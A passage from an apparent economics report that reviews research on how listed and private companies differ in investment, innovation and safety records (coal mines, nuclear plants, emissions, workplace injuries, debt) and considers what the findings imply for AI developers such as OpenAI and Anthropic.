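The other terms control for profitability and for conditions in each year. Because the equation includes each company's own average, it compares a company with itself in better and worse years. The estimate of *b* was 0.118 and the estimate of *d* was −0.091, so the slope was 0.118 for private companies and 0.027 for listed ones. The table uses these slopes to show how much more a company with $100 million of assets would invest in a year if its sales growth rose from 5% to 15%.

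| Group | Slope | Extra investment |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies, matched sample | 0.118 | $1.18 million |
| Listed companies, matched sample | 0.027 | $0.27 million |
| Private companies, 2008–2011 only | 0.053 | $0.53 million |
| Listed companies, 2008–2011 only | 0.012 | $0.12 million |
| Private companies in industries where share prices ignore earnings news | 0.113 | $1.13 million |
| Listed companies in the same industries | 0.091 | $0.91 million |
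| Smaller nine-tenths of all listed companies | about 0.04 | about $0.4 million |
| Largest tenth of all listed companies | 0.162 | $1.62 million |

Private companies also invested more on average, 6.8% of their assets a year against 3.7% for listed companies.

Asker and colleagues found the same gap when they measured each company's investment opportunities by the average Q of the listed companies in its industry instead of by sales growth. They also looked at 40 changes in state corporate tax rates, since a lower tax makes the same project more profitable. Private companies invested more after tax cuts and less after tax rises, whereas listed companies barely reacted.

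Asker and colleagues also tested their prediction that the gap would vanish where share prices don't react to earnings news. In industries where the earnings response coefficient was zero, the slopes of listed and private companies were statistically indistinguishable. As the coefficient rose, the slope of listed companies fell and that of private companies didn't change. This is the best evidence that short-termism caused the gap, because other explanations, such as managers of listed companies preferring a quiet life, wouldn't produce this pattern. Listed companies were also less responsive if many of their shareholders traded in and out quickly, or if they habitually met or beat analysts' earnings forecasts.

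To isolate the effect of listing, Asker and colleagues followed 90 companies that listed between 1990 and 2007 only so that existing owners could sell their shares. These companies raised no new money, so the main change was in who owned them. After listing, they invested less and became less responsive to investment opportunities, until they were indistinguishable from similar companies that had listed earlier. However, the owners chose when to sell, and may have done so because they expected fewer good opportunities. Asker and colleagues did not claim that listing caused the change.

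Their result has an exception that matters for AI. When they sorted all listed companies into ten groups by size, nine groups had slopes of about 0.04, but the largest companies had a slope of 0.162, which was also steeper than that of the private companies. The matched sample contained few companies this large, since 71% of its listed companies came from the smallest tenth. The low responsiveness therefore applied to most listed companies by number, but not to the very large ones, which probably held most of the assets.

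### In natural gas, private companies responded less

Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, addressed the problem of measuring opportunities by studying 74,670 drilling projects in the American gas industry. Every producer sells the same product at about the same price, so the gas price measures opportunity equally well for listed and private companies. Most of their investment consists of drilling wells, which researchers can count.

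An earlier version of the study appears in Gilje's *Essays in Corporate Finance* (2014). It covers 380 private and 92 listed producers between 1997 and 2012, and finds that private producers changed their drilling 60% less than comparable listed producers when the gas price changed.

The gap was widest for expensive projects. Around 2003, drillers learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing (fracking), which cracks rock by pumping in fluid at high pressure. This made it profitable to extract gas from shale, a rock that holds it tightly. Over the next seven years, shale discoveries in 102 counties gave the producers already working there an opportunity they hadn't planned for. Listed producers increased their drilling in those counties by 40%, while private producers didn't increase theirs. A shale well cost between $6.7 million and $9.5 million, whereas an ordinary well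 usually cost less than $1 million. Private producers did drill more ordinary wells when gas prices rose.

Private producers were capable of drilling shale wells, too. In two Oklahoma shale fields, their wells cost about as much as listed producers' wells and yielded about as much gas. But in the two fields where Gilje and Taillard could track sales of drilling rights, private producers sold theirs to listed companies 63% of the time, while listed producers sold theirs 21% of the time, and only to other listed companies. So somebody still drilled the wells, though the private owners probably couldn't raise the money to do so themselves.

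Gilje and Taillard found little sign of another possible explanation, that listed producers were drilling too much because their managers were spending other people's money. When gas prices were low, listed and private producers invested at similar rates. When the researchers left out the listed companies whose managers and directors owned the fewest shares, where overspending should be worst, the gap widened from 60% to 73%. Listed producers also had little idle cash to waste. They raised about a third of their investment spending from outside, and raised more when gas prices were high (15% of assets) than when they were low (6%).

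### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement disappears when industries are examined separately. Gilje reports that when Asker and colleagues restricted their data to gas producers, they got the same result as he and Taillard. He also notes that gas producers' share prices react less to earnings news than those of the median listed company, so short-termism should be weak there, while listed companies still have an advantage in raising money.

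The two samples also differed in how much the private companies needed that money. Nearly all the private companies that Asker and colleagues matched came from the largest quarter of the Sageworks data, and two of the three researchers had found elsewhere that companies of that size weren't short of finance. The private gas producers, by contrast, faced wells costing at least seven times as much as the ones they were used to. This explanation fits a 2017 study of many industries, *Do Public Firms Respond to Investment Opportunities More than Private Firms?*, in which Maksimovic, Phillips and Yang found that listed companies' advantage in responsiveness was greatest in industries that need a lot of capital and depend on outsiders for it.

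Maksimovic, Phillips and Yang also dispute the broader finding, arguing in *Are Public Firms Really Myopic?* (2020) that matching by size pairs companies that aren't comparable. A private company as large as a listed one is usually a success, while a listed company small enough to match a private one may be in decline. In the matched sample of Asker and colleagues, private companies earned an average return on assets of 11.1%, while listed companies lost 2.8%. Among all the companies in the data, listed ones did better than private ones. A declining company has good reason not to build a new factory when its sales pick up for a year, so the matching could make listed companies look unresponsive.

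Asker and colleagues tested for this by repeating their analysis with companies that also had similar sales growth, profitability, debt and cash. In this sample, listed companies were slightly more profitable than the private companies they were matched with, and the gap remained. It also remained when the researchers matched companies two years before one of them listed. These checks address the simplest form of the objection, but matching can't control for differences that don't appear in companies' accounts.

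In *Do IPO Firms Become Myopic?* (2023), the final version of the critique, Maksimovic, Phillips and Yang used US Census Bureau records covering almost six million firm-years. They matched companies that held an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, with private companies that had been similar at birth and just before the offering. For five years after listing, the listed companies responded more than the private ones when demand for their industry's products grew. Much of the difference came from buying other businesses. After that the advantage faded but didn't reverse, and they found no underinvestment even in industries where they expected stock market pressure to be strongest. This contradicts the evidence from earnings news, although Asker and colleagues measured fixed assets while the census records cover jobs and payroll.

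Companies that list are also unusual from the start. Among the 1% of new companies that looked most likely to list, those that did were 29 times as large as ordinary companies after fifteen years, and those that stayed private were 14 times as large. Initial quality therefore explains about half of the listed companies' later size. Listing explains at most the other half, since luck and unobserved differences in quality also contributed.

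Studies of newly listed companies may disagree because they sampled different companies. Asker and colleagues chose companies that raised no money when they listed, whereas Maksimovic and colleagues included those that did, and most companies list to raise money. New money would help a company respond to investment opportunities, but scattered shareholders might make it respond less. If both effects are real, a company that lists to fund its growth should become more responsive for a few years, and one that lists so its founders can cash out should become less responsive.

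### Responding well and responding a lot

A company that responds strongly to an opportunity may still misjudge it. In *Do Public and Private Firms Behave Differently?*, Sheen (2019) studied when American producers of seven commodity chemicals expanded their capacity between 1989 and 2006. Private producers were more likely than listed ones to expand before prices and output rose, and less likely to expand before they fell. Sheen suggests that listed companies may expect past booms to continue, or that their managers have less at stake because they own less of the company. According to the University of Oregon's *Research highlights how public and private companies differ*, he also found that private companies tended to sell assets to listed ones just before a downturn.

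This makes the sales of gas drilling rights harder to interpret. Private owners might sell to a listed company because they can't afford to develop an asset, or because they think the buyer is overpaying. The first explanation fits gas better. A typical shale well needed a gas price of about $3.80 per thousand cubic feet to break even, and the annual average price fell below that in only two of the ten years from 2003 to 2012. On those figures, the buyers usually had a profitable project.

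The value of a quick response also depends on how long the investment takes to pay off. Gilje and Taillard noted in an early draft, *Do Public Firms Invest Differently than Private Firms?* (2012), that drilling a well takes about three weeks. Much of its gas comes out early, so today's price is a good guide to what the well will earn. A chemical plant takes much longer to build. If a price level lasts two years on average and the plant takes three years to build, a manager who builds whenever prices are high will often open a plant in a slump. That manager would lose money despite having a steep slope in a regression like the one Asker and colleagues used. A manager who ignored today's price and correctly forecast the next cycle would make money with a flat slope.

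The gas and chemicals studies can therefore both be right. Listed companies react faster when an opportunity is obvious and expensive, and private ones may judge better when the payoff is years away. The claim about private companies is much less secure, because Sheen's evidence comes from only seven products.

### Research and innovation

Sageworks doesn't record private companies' research spending, which is a serious gap if listed companies invest less in buildings and more in research. To test whether this could explain their result, Asker and colleagues added research spending to investment for the listed companies alone. The difference in slopes shrank only from 0.091 to 0.082, but the test couldn't account for private companies' research.

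*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) compares listed and private companies using a representative sample of American corporate tax returns. An earlier version, *The Long and the Short of It* (2019), points out that the law requires both kinds of company to report taxable income in the same way, so differences in the data are less likely to come from differences in reporting. The 2021 paper found that the two invested similar amounts in physical capital, but that listed companies spent about 50% more on research relative to their assets than similar private ones. Research also made up a larger share of listed companies' investment, by 7.4 percentage points.

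Feldman and colleagues found some sign of short-termism. Listed companies' research advantage shrank, but didn't disappear, when shareholders put more pressure on earnings. These results concern how much companies spend, not how much they change their spending when opportunities improve.

The difference may also come from which companies choose to list. *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a research summary, reports that companies devoted an average of 17 percentage points more of their investment to research after listing than before. Companies that left the stock market cut that share sharply. The researchers accept that listing might not have caused the increase, because a company that already planned more research could have listed to pay for it.

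Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, has the strongest design for separating the effect of listing from the choice to list. He compared companies that completed a planned listing with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. A direct comparison could mislead because companies with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw, so he used movements in the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, while banks were gauging demand for the shares. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with how inventive it will be five years later. Almost a third of the listings abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were abandoned in 2000, when the dot-com bubble collapsed, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013).

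The average quality of the listed companies' patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after listing, while companies that stayed private continued as before. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after a listing and more likely to start new ventures, according to Dworin's summary of the research. One possible reason is that early employees become rich when they can sell their shares. The inventors who stayed became less productive. But Bernstein also found that listed companies hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside, so the decline in their own patents overstates how much innovation they lost.

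Together with the tax data, this suggests that listing may increase a company's research funding but make its research less daring. Patents are an imperfect measure of daring, and many companies keep their best ideas secret. But a study that doesn't use patents suggests the same thing.

*Access to Capital and Investment Composition* (Liu, Schiff and Swem, 2019) examines 11,254 fracked oil wells in North Dakota. It defines a frontier well as the first that anyone had fracked in its field, which made its output hard to predict. Frontier wells made up 6.1% of listed companies' drilling on average, and private companies' share was 4.2 to 8.6 percentage points higher.

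Liu and colleagues found that private companies drilled a larger share of frontier wells partly because they had less money, though their owners might also be bolder. Drilling rights in proven areas were expensive, so poorer companies had to look elsewhere. When a private company had $1 million more in recent oil production to draw on, it cut its share of frontier wells by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Listed companies changed their mix less. If the same holds elsewhere, a private company could become somewhat less willing to try new things as it gets richer, even if it never lists.

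### Which findings carry over to AI developers?

Private gas producers held back from shale drilling because it needs a lot of capital and they couldn't raise enough. AI development also needs a lot of capital, but the largest private developers have raised enormous sums, so listed developers won't necessarily respond more. No private company in these studies had funding on the scale of the $122 billion that investors committed to OpenAI in March 2026. That sum was about 9,000 times the assets of the average private company that Asker and colleagues studied, and more than 40 times those of the average listed one.

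The gas result therefore applies better to smaller private developers, such as Mistral and Moonshot. If the cost of training a leading model rises as sharply as the cost of a gas well did, they may have to leave the opportunity to others. The result could also apply to OpenAI if private money runs short. Its slow fundraising in autumn 2026 makes that plausible. Private gas producers sold their drilling rights to listed companies, whereas OpenAI has sold stakes in itself to listed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which let it keep building.

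For listed AI developers, the result for the largest tenth is the relevant one, because Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are far bigger than the small listed companies that accounted for the fourfold gap. If the old pattern holds, they should respond to investment opportunities at least as strongly as private companies do. However, the estimates are from 2002 to 2011 and describe how companies invested when their sales grew, whereas AI developers often invest before they have any sales.

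The idea that private companies escape short-term pressure also assumes that they have few shareholders and are run by their controlling owner. Asker and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve survey of larger private companies in which 94% had fewer than ten shareholders, and the controlling shareholder managed 83% of the companies. DeepSeek fits that description reasonably well, but OpenAI, with its many investors, doesn't. Anthropic is listed, but its founders have enough votes not to fear a hostile takeover. They may still have other reasons to care about the share price.

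Anthropic listed to raise money, so it resembles the companies in the census study more than the 90 whose owners were selling their shares. It should therefore respond more to growth in demand over the next few years than it would have as a private company. Bernstein's result is less encouraging for Anthropic's research. If its staff behave like the inventors he studied, more of them will leave now that they can sell their shares, and some will start competitors. But Anthropic also has the money to replace them and to buy other companies' work, as the listed companies in his study did.

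AI investments pay off at different speeds. A developer can rent more chips for a popular model within weeks if a supplier has them to spare, and the gas evidence is a fair guide to that decision. New data centres take years to build and come with long contracts for computing power, so they are more like chemical plants. A developer that rushed to build whenever demand was strong would look highly responsive, but the data centres might open just as demand weakened.

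A listing may also change how a developer's private rivals invest. Badertscher, Shroff and White (2013), in *Externalities of Public Firm Presence*, found that private companies responded more to investment opportunities in industries with more listed companies. They attribute this to the information listed companies must publish, which helps everyone in the industry judge its prospects. OpenAI can now read in Anthropic's accounts how much customers pay and what it costs to serve them, so Anthropic's listing could make OpenAI more responsive even while OpenAI stays private.

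## Do listed or private companies have better safety records?

Listed gas producers drilled more wells than private ones when drilling was profitable. Listed coal producers got more out of their mines than private ones but broke more safety rules. Listed companies also emitted more greenhouse gas than comparable private companies without private equity backing. Across American workplaces, however, listed companies had fewer injuries, and nuclear plants did not become less safe after regulated utilities sold them to companies that depended on market prices. How soon a lapse costs the owner money explains more of this pattern than whether the owner is listed, but not all of it.

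### Coal mines that changed owners

Between 1985 and 2018, American coal mines with listed owners averaged 0.044 deaths a year, and those with private owners averaged 0.016. But the listed owners' mines were bigger, with an average of 137 workers compared with 38, and had fewer deaths per worker. Comparisons like these can mislead in either direction, because listed and private companies tend to own different kinds of mine.

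Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, compared each coal mine with itself before and after it moved between private and listed ownership, in either direction, so the type of coal, the mining method and the natural ventilation stayed the same. Private mines became listed when a listed company bought them or when their owner sold shares on an exchange.

The data came from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Its inspectors record each violation of the safety rules and judge how likely it is to cause an accident. After a mine became listed, its output per hour worked rose by 13.2%, and violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%. The number of more dangerous violations didn't clearly change. Violations rose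 only in the third of mines whose productivity had grown most over their lifetimes, so managers seem to have traded safety for output.

Deaths rose by an estimated 0.097 per mine a year, more than four times the average of 0.022 across all the mines. The increase cannot be that large for listed mines in general, because they averaged only 0.044 deaths a year. The estimate comes from the mines that changed status, where a few deaths could have changed it a lot. It is therefore better evidence that deaths rose than of the size of the rise.

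Gilje and Wittry also examined whether trading safety for output was profitable. An average mine that produced 13.2% more coal with the same staff would sell an extra $3.19 million of it a year. When a miner died, the owner's share price fell by an average of 1.41% over the next ten days, which cost shareholders about $31.6 million. Multiplying this by 0.097, the estimated number of extra deaths per mine each year, gives $3.06 million a year. Gilje and Wittry concluded that listed companies increase risk until doing so is no longer profitable. But the two figures match only if the death estimate is right, and the second excludes the losses to miners and their families.

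Gilje and Wittry kept their main conclusion in a June 2022 revision, but their summary no longer described the decline in safety as dramatic. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) used the same data source but covered a longer period and more mines. The table compares its results with the 2021 results.

| | Gilje and Wittry, 2021 | Chen and Wittry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | 4,257 | 5,332 |
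| Owners | 1,411 | 1,614 |
| Owners listed at some point | 68 | 67 |
| Output per hour after listing | Up 13.2% | Up 10.5% |
| Violations unlikely to cause an accident | Up 57% | Up 29% |
| Violations more likely to cause an accident | No clear change | Up 45% |

Both studies found that mines produced more and broke more rules once they had listed owners, but they disagree about which rules. Gilje and Wittry (2021) found that listed companies accepted more of the unlikely risks, but saw no sign that they were reckless. In the newer study, the likelier risks rose more. The two studies also used different statistical methods, so neither answer on this point is secure.

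A weakness of both studies is that fewer than 5% of the owners were ever listed. Thousands of mine records therefore describe the decisions of fewer than 70 companies, and one big deal could sway the result. For example, International Coal Group both listed and bought another producer, Horizon Natural Resources, in 2005, though Chen and Wittry got similar results without either company. They also found that output and violations rose in the year a mine became listed and not before, so listed companies probably weren't just buying mines that were already becoming more dangerous. Still, owners chose when to list and which mines to buy, and Gilje and Wittry call their results correlations.

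### Why listed owners took more risks

The whole increase in output and violations came in years when the local coal price fell. An owner who runs a mining company knows when coal prices caused a bad year. Scattered shareholders can't easily tell bad luck from bad management, so the managers of a listed company may push for output to protect their jobs. If this is right, a bad market signal made listed companies less careful but had little effect on private ones.

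Gilje and Wittry tested how mine owners behaved when the regulator's office moved further away. MSHA opens, closes and moves its offices to reduce the time inspectors spend driving, and a typical office in the sample covered 26 mines, so no single mine was likely to cause a move. They looked at mines whose inspectors' office became at least 60 miles further away, which adds about two hours to a round trip. They compared these mines, before and after the change, with mines whose office moved at least 60 miles closer or hardly moved. After an office moved away, mines with listed owners produced more per hour and committed more violations, while mines with private owners didn't change.

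The true increase in violations may have been larger, because an inspector with less time at a mine probably misses more. But few mines changed offices, and fewer still had listed owners. The result fits the idea that private owners' care depended less on being watched.

One reason could be that private owners knew their miners. Listing changed safety and output only at mines within about 105 miles of the company's headquarters, where a private owner was most likely to live near the workers. Among private owners, sole proprietors and partnerships ran safer but less productive mines than corporations did. These findings are compatible with amoral drift, since listing transferred ownership from people who felt responsible for the harm to shareholders who didn't.

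Chen and Wittry offer a different explanation, based on how owners supervise managers. In the companies whose share sales they could examine, the controlling shareholder's stake fell from about 60% to just over 30% at listing. Shareholders with smaller stakes have less reason to watch managers closely, so the company relies more on bonuses. Suppose a manager has a 50% chance of meeting the year's output target if the mine runs normally, and an 80% chance if it skips maintenance. A $100,000 bonus for meeting the target makes skipping maintenance worth $30,000 to the manager on average. The company could remove this temptation by paying the same bonus for any reasonable year's output, but output would then be a weaker measure of the manager's effort, and the company would have to pay more to get the same effort.

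Owners will choose the cheaper bonus if they bear only part of the cost of accidents. Chen and Wittry note that a typical mine has one maintenance shift for every three production shifts. To get 10.5% more coal from the same staff, the mine would have to convert roughly a quarter to a third of its maintenance shifts to production.

Several results support this account. The rise in output and serious violations came entirely from companies that paid their chief executive a bonus just after listing. It was smaller where at least half the directors were independent, where long-term institutional investors held more of the shares, and where the miners' union was present. Each extra unscheduled inspection at neighbouring mines was associated with about 12% fewer violations at mines with listed owners. The rise was also confined to companies whose managers and directors owned less than 25% of the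 shares, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they owned less than 4% in three-quarters of the companies.

Chen and Wittry's most ambitious test uses two investors that had to sell for political reasons. In 2015, California and Norway ordered the pension fund CalPERS and the manager of Norway's oil fund to sell shares in producers of thermal coal, which power stations burn. The orders didn't cover producers of metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. Both investors were known for challenging managers over pay and boards. After they sold, output per hour and violations rose at listed thermal coal producers but not at metallurgical coal producers. Thermal producers also raised the profit targets for managers' bonuses by about 60%.

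However, the two funds together had owned only about 1% of the average company, and the bonus data cover 22 companies. American power stations were also switching from coal to gas in those years. If falling prices push listed companies to take risks, as Gilje and Wittry found, the shrinking market for thermal coal might have had a similar effect without any change in who monitored the companies.

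Chen and Wittry doubt that short-termism caused the increase in injuries and deaths. Short-termism should raise this year's profit and hurt later shareholders, but injuries and deaths rose soon after listing. Thermal producers also became no more likely to meet or narrowly beat earnings forecasts after the two funds sold. Chen and Wittry think the harm fell on workers and the public, so telling shareholders to be patient wouldn't help, but heavier penalties might.

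### How scrutiny changes behaviour

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, owned by the listed company Massey Energy. Inspectors had recorded nearly 1,700 violations there in the previous two years, with fines of just over $3 million. An independent investigation found that Massey "placed the drive to produce above worker safety". The 2021 sample excludes the mine because MSHA classed it as a joint venture, so the explosion didn't inflate the death estimate.

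Later that year, the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Gilje and Wittry cite a 2017 study by Christensen and colleagues, which found that safety then improved at those owners' mines and output per worker fell. The government already published these records, but putting them in reports that investors read seems to have made managers act on them.

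*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* reports that disasters have a similar effect on other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at those mines were between 18% and 80% lower and productivity was 11% lower. The lost output was worth 2.51 times as much as the extra safety, by standard estimates of the value of lives and injuries. A more dangerous mine may therefore produce more value overall, but the miners bear the risk while shareholders receive much of the gain.

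Outside coal mining, listed companies report lower injury rates than private ones. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) compares injury records that American employers sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and finds 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. Within the same workplace over time, the gap was wider, and the injury rate was about 15% lower when the parent company was listed. Companies report these injuries themselves, and many go unreported, so some of the difference could reflect record-keeping.

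Claire Liang, a co-author of the study, attributed the difference to public attention in an interview for Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours*. Journalists and regulators can't watch every company, so they concentrate on the visible ones. The study found that the media covered safety problems more at listed companies than at private ones, and that injuries rose more at listed companies when local newspapers closed. Regulators also made more unscheduled visits to listed companies and fined them more heavily. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found lower injury rates at companies followed by more stock analysts, although analysts' forecasts can also add to pressure for short-term profit.

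Inspection frequency may explain why coal was different. OSHA inspects rarely and irregularly, so a company's visibility can affect whether it is inspected at all. MSHA must inspect every mine, and Chen and Wittry found no difference in how closely it watched listed and private owners. Listing may therefore add a lot of scrutiny to a warehouse company but very little to a coal company, which still faces the pressure for output.

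### Greenhouse gases

Shive and Forster studied greenhouse gases because, unlike a mining accident, a ton of carbon dioxide harms no particular person, and cutting it usually costs money. In government records from 2007 to 2016, private companies without private equity backing emitted about 33% less than listed companies with similar revenue, assets and debt in the same industry and state, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Among the largest emitters, such as power companies, the gap was about 72%. Emissions from private companies backed by private equity were rarely distinguishable from those of listed ones.

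These results depend on the adjustments. In the raw figures, independent private companies emitted less in total but more per dollar of revenue. Independent private companies were only 8.4% of the companies with emissions data, and private equity-backed companies were 2.3%, so a modest difference between private equity-backed and listed companies could have gone undetected. In the energy industry, the most common type of private company was the customer-owned cooperative, and we can't infer much about founder-owned companies from its low emissions.

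Stock market pressure may explain part of the gap. Among listed companies, those whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises emitted more. Companies with larger boards and more mutual fund shareholders emitted less. The Environmental Protection Agency was also less likely to penalize independent private companies, though this difference weakened when Shive and Forster matched each one with a similar listed company.

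### Nuclear plants sold by utilities

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold or spun off about half of the country's nuclear reactors. Regulators had set the utilities' prices largely according to their costs, while the new owners sold power at market prices. Some politicians feared that the new owners would neglect safety, but others expected better management. Entergy, one of the largest buyers, was itself a listed company, so the sales mainly changed how owners earned money rather than whether their shares traded on an exchange.

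*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that stayed with utilities. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Hausman noted in a summary of the research that other economists had found these plants also raised their output by about 10 percentage points. A running reactor produces power far more cheaply than the fossil-fuel plants it competes with, so each day it is closed costs its owner a lot of money, though it cost less for a utility that could pass its costs on to customers.

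*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) disputes the size of the improvement. After corrections to the data and methods, the effect on unplanned power changes shrank, and it disappeared when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman's more cautious 2011 draft found that safety didn't get worse and sometimes improved. That finding is more reliable, and it still means that plants, unlike the coal mines, can produce more without measurably more danger.

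None of this measures the chance of a meltdown. Hausman assumed that small incidents and disasters go together, but an owner pays for small incidents, while limited liability protects it from most of the cost of a disaster. She also thought the result depended on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep earning money by running a faulty reactor. An owner about to close a plant for good would have less reason to repair it, because it would have few future profits to protect.

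### Private equity buyouts

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that workplaces became safer after private equity firms bought listed companies, and Bernstein and Sheen found that restaurants' health records improved after private equity buyouts. Private equity firms plan to sell within a few years, which could lead them to neglect anything that pays off slowly. Shive and Forster, who cite both studies, caution that the improvements may have been profitable before the investors planned to sell.

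In American nursing homes, by contrast, Gupta, Howell and colleagues found that short-stay Medicare patients were about a tenth more likely to die if private equity owned the home. Nurse staffing also fell. Families often can't judge the quality of nursing, and the government pays for most of these stays, so a home can save money on staff without immediately losing income, whereas a restaurant that fails a health inspection may have to close the same day.

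### Does the cost to the owner explain the pattern?

These cases suggest that owners protect safety where a lapse costs them money soon and visibly, and neglect harms that are rare or that fall on other people. The table applies this idea to each case.

| Case | Cost of a lapse to the owner | What happened to safety | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines that became listed | Small fines, and a rare fall in the share price | Worse | Partly: violations rose even where accidents were likely |
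| Mine safety records in financial reports | More visible to investors | Better | Yes |
| Injuries at listed companies in general | More press coverage, inspections and fines | Better than at private companies | Yes |
| Greenhouse gases | Very little | Independent private companies emitted least | No: private owners had little to lose either |
| Nuclear plants sold by utilities | Lost sales while the plant is closed | No worse, perhaps better | Yes, for incidents that close plants |
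| Restaurants bought by private equity | Closure, or customers staying away | Better | Yes |
| Injuries after buyouts of listed companies | Much the same before and after | Better | Not by itself |
| Nursing homes bought by private equity | Slow to appear, because patients can't easily judge care | Worse | Yes |

The idea works best for owners who care mainly about returns, whether stock market investors or private equity firms. It works poorly for private owners who were more careful than their financial interests required. Independent private companies limited their emissions even when polluting cost them almost nothing, and private mine owners didn't become less careful when inspectors moved away. Some owners therefore seem to care about the harm itself, as Hart and Zingales assumed.

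Injuries fell after buyouts, but the cost of injuries alone can't explain why, because an injured worker costs a listed company about as much as it costs a private equity firm. Perhaps private equity firms supervise managers more closely, which would fit Chen and Wittry's account, or are freer to spend on equipment that takes a few years to pay off.

An explanation like this is also easy to fit to cases once their outcomes are known. "Soon" and "visibly" are loose words, and someone could have argued in advance that losing $31.6 million in market value would be enough to make coal companies careful. The moved inspection offices and the new rule on financial reports are stronger evidence than the rest of the table, because in both cases lapses became more or less visible while the mines stayed the same.

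### Which of these harms do AI harms resemble?

Many AI failures quickly cost the developer money because affected customers can switch to a rival. Evidence from restaurants and nuclear plants suggests that profit-seeking owners of both listed and private companies will work hard to prevent such failures.

Other AI harms are more like carbon emissions, because they fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears the losses and the developer may not lose a single customer. The worst possible accidents, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, are also rare, like nuclear meltdowns. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1% a year. A manager who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens, after collecting five years of rewards for releasing models quickly. Testing before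 a release is like a maintenance shift in a mine, because it delays output and its benefit is that an accident doesn't happen.

A developer that prevents everyday failures may therefore look safer than it is. Preventing them attracts customers but might not make rare disasters less likely. Hausman could assume that a well-run reactor is less likely to melt down. The link is less certain with AI, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

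The comparison with mines and power plants fails in several ways, most importantly on inspection. Mine inspectors can stop production and the nuclear regulator can shut a reactor, but AI developers don't face compulsory inspections of that kind. The nuclear industry's improvement may have depended on a regulator that could make owners lose sales over hidden faults, so AI developers can't be expected to improve in the same way without one.

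Inspectors can also use decades of accident records to judge how likely a fault is to kill someone. Advanced AI has no such records, so a rule like Dodd-Frank's would be harder to write. A mine owner can report the number of violations in the past year, and a developer could similarly report how many safety tests its models failed, but it might have designed the tests itself and would have a reason to run fewer.

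Listing probably adds less scrutiny in AI than in most industries. Journalists follow OpenAI as closely as any listed company, so the advantage that *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* found for listed companies may be small among the best-known developers. Listing could matter more for a little-known developer whose models are nearly as capable. Even at famous companies, journalists may not learn of a failed test inside a laboratory, which is easier to hide than an injured worker.

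Private developers also differ from the private mine owners who held back. Those owners often lived near the people at risk. The people whom an AI model might harm could be anywhere, so being private doesn't give OpenAI the local ties of a family mining company. Its foundation is supposed to provide the concern for others that those ties encouraged. AI researchers do have some of the influence that the miners' union had, though, because they are scarce and well paid and can resign publicly without struggling to find other work.

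How the coal results apply to Anthropic depends on which part of ownership mattered. Its founders kept most of the general votes, so they haven't lost control as a mining family might. But they own 10% of the shares, well below the 25% under which Chen and Wittry found that mines became more dangerous. Chen and Wittry measured managers' shareholdings and didn't separate votes from the claim on profits. If mines were safer because owners could overrule the pressure for output, Anthropic's founders have kept most of that power. If mines were safer because the people in charge owned enough of the company to watch it closely, Anthropic looks more like the mining companies whose records got worse.

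## Do debt, shortage of cash and limited liability make companies take more risk?

How careful a company is may also depend on how much money it has and how much its owners can lose, whether it is publicly traded or private. A company that is short of cash may skip maintenance and tests it knows are worthwhile, and more money should make it safer. A company with plenty of cash may still gamble because limited liability caps its owners' losses. Giving that company more money to grow won't necessarily make it more careful, but making its owners bear more of the harm might.

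### Cutting safety to save cash

Safety spending is easy to cut when money is tight, because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), the federal Chemical Safety Board partly blamed managers' decision, under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was making large profits at the time, so a plant can have a tight budget even inside a rich company.

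Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. Most of the companies were listed, so the results mainly reflect differences in funding rather than listing. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between companies), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year, and its rate of injuries that kept someone off work was 6.5% higher. Injuries didn't predict later debt, so they probably didn't cause the borrowing.

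Something else, such as a change in how well managers ran the company, could still have raised both. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore examined three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The credit squeeze of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that had to repay a lot of debt at once. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses.

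| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injury rate | Estimated fall in injuries if cash flow rose by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | Owned by companies with foreign profits | About 2.4% lower | 8.7% |
| Credit squeeze | Owned by companies with a lot of debt due within a year | About 2.8% higher | 11.9% |
| Oil price swings | Owned by oil producers, but outside the oil industry | About 2.2% lower for each doubling of the price | 8.4% |

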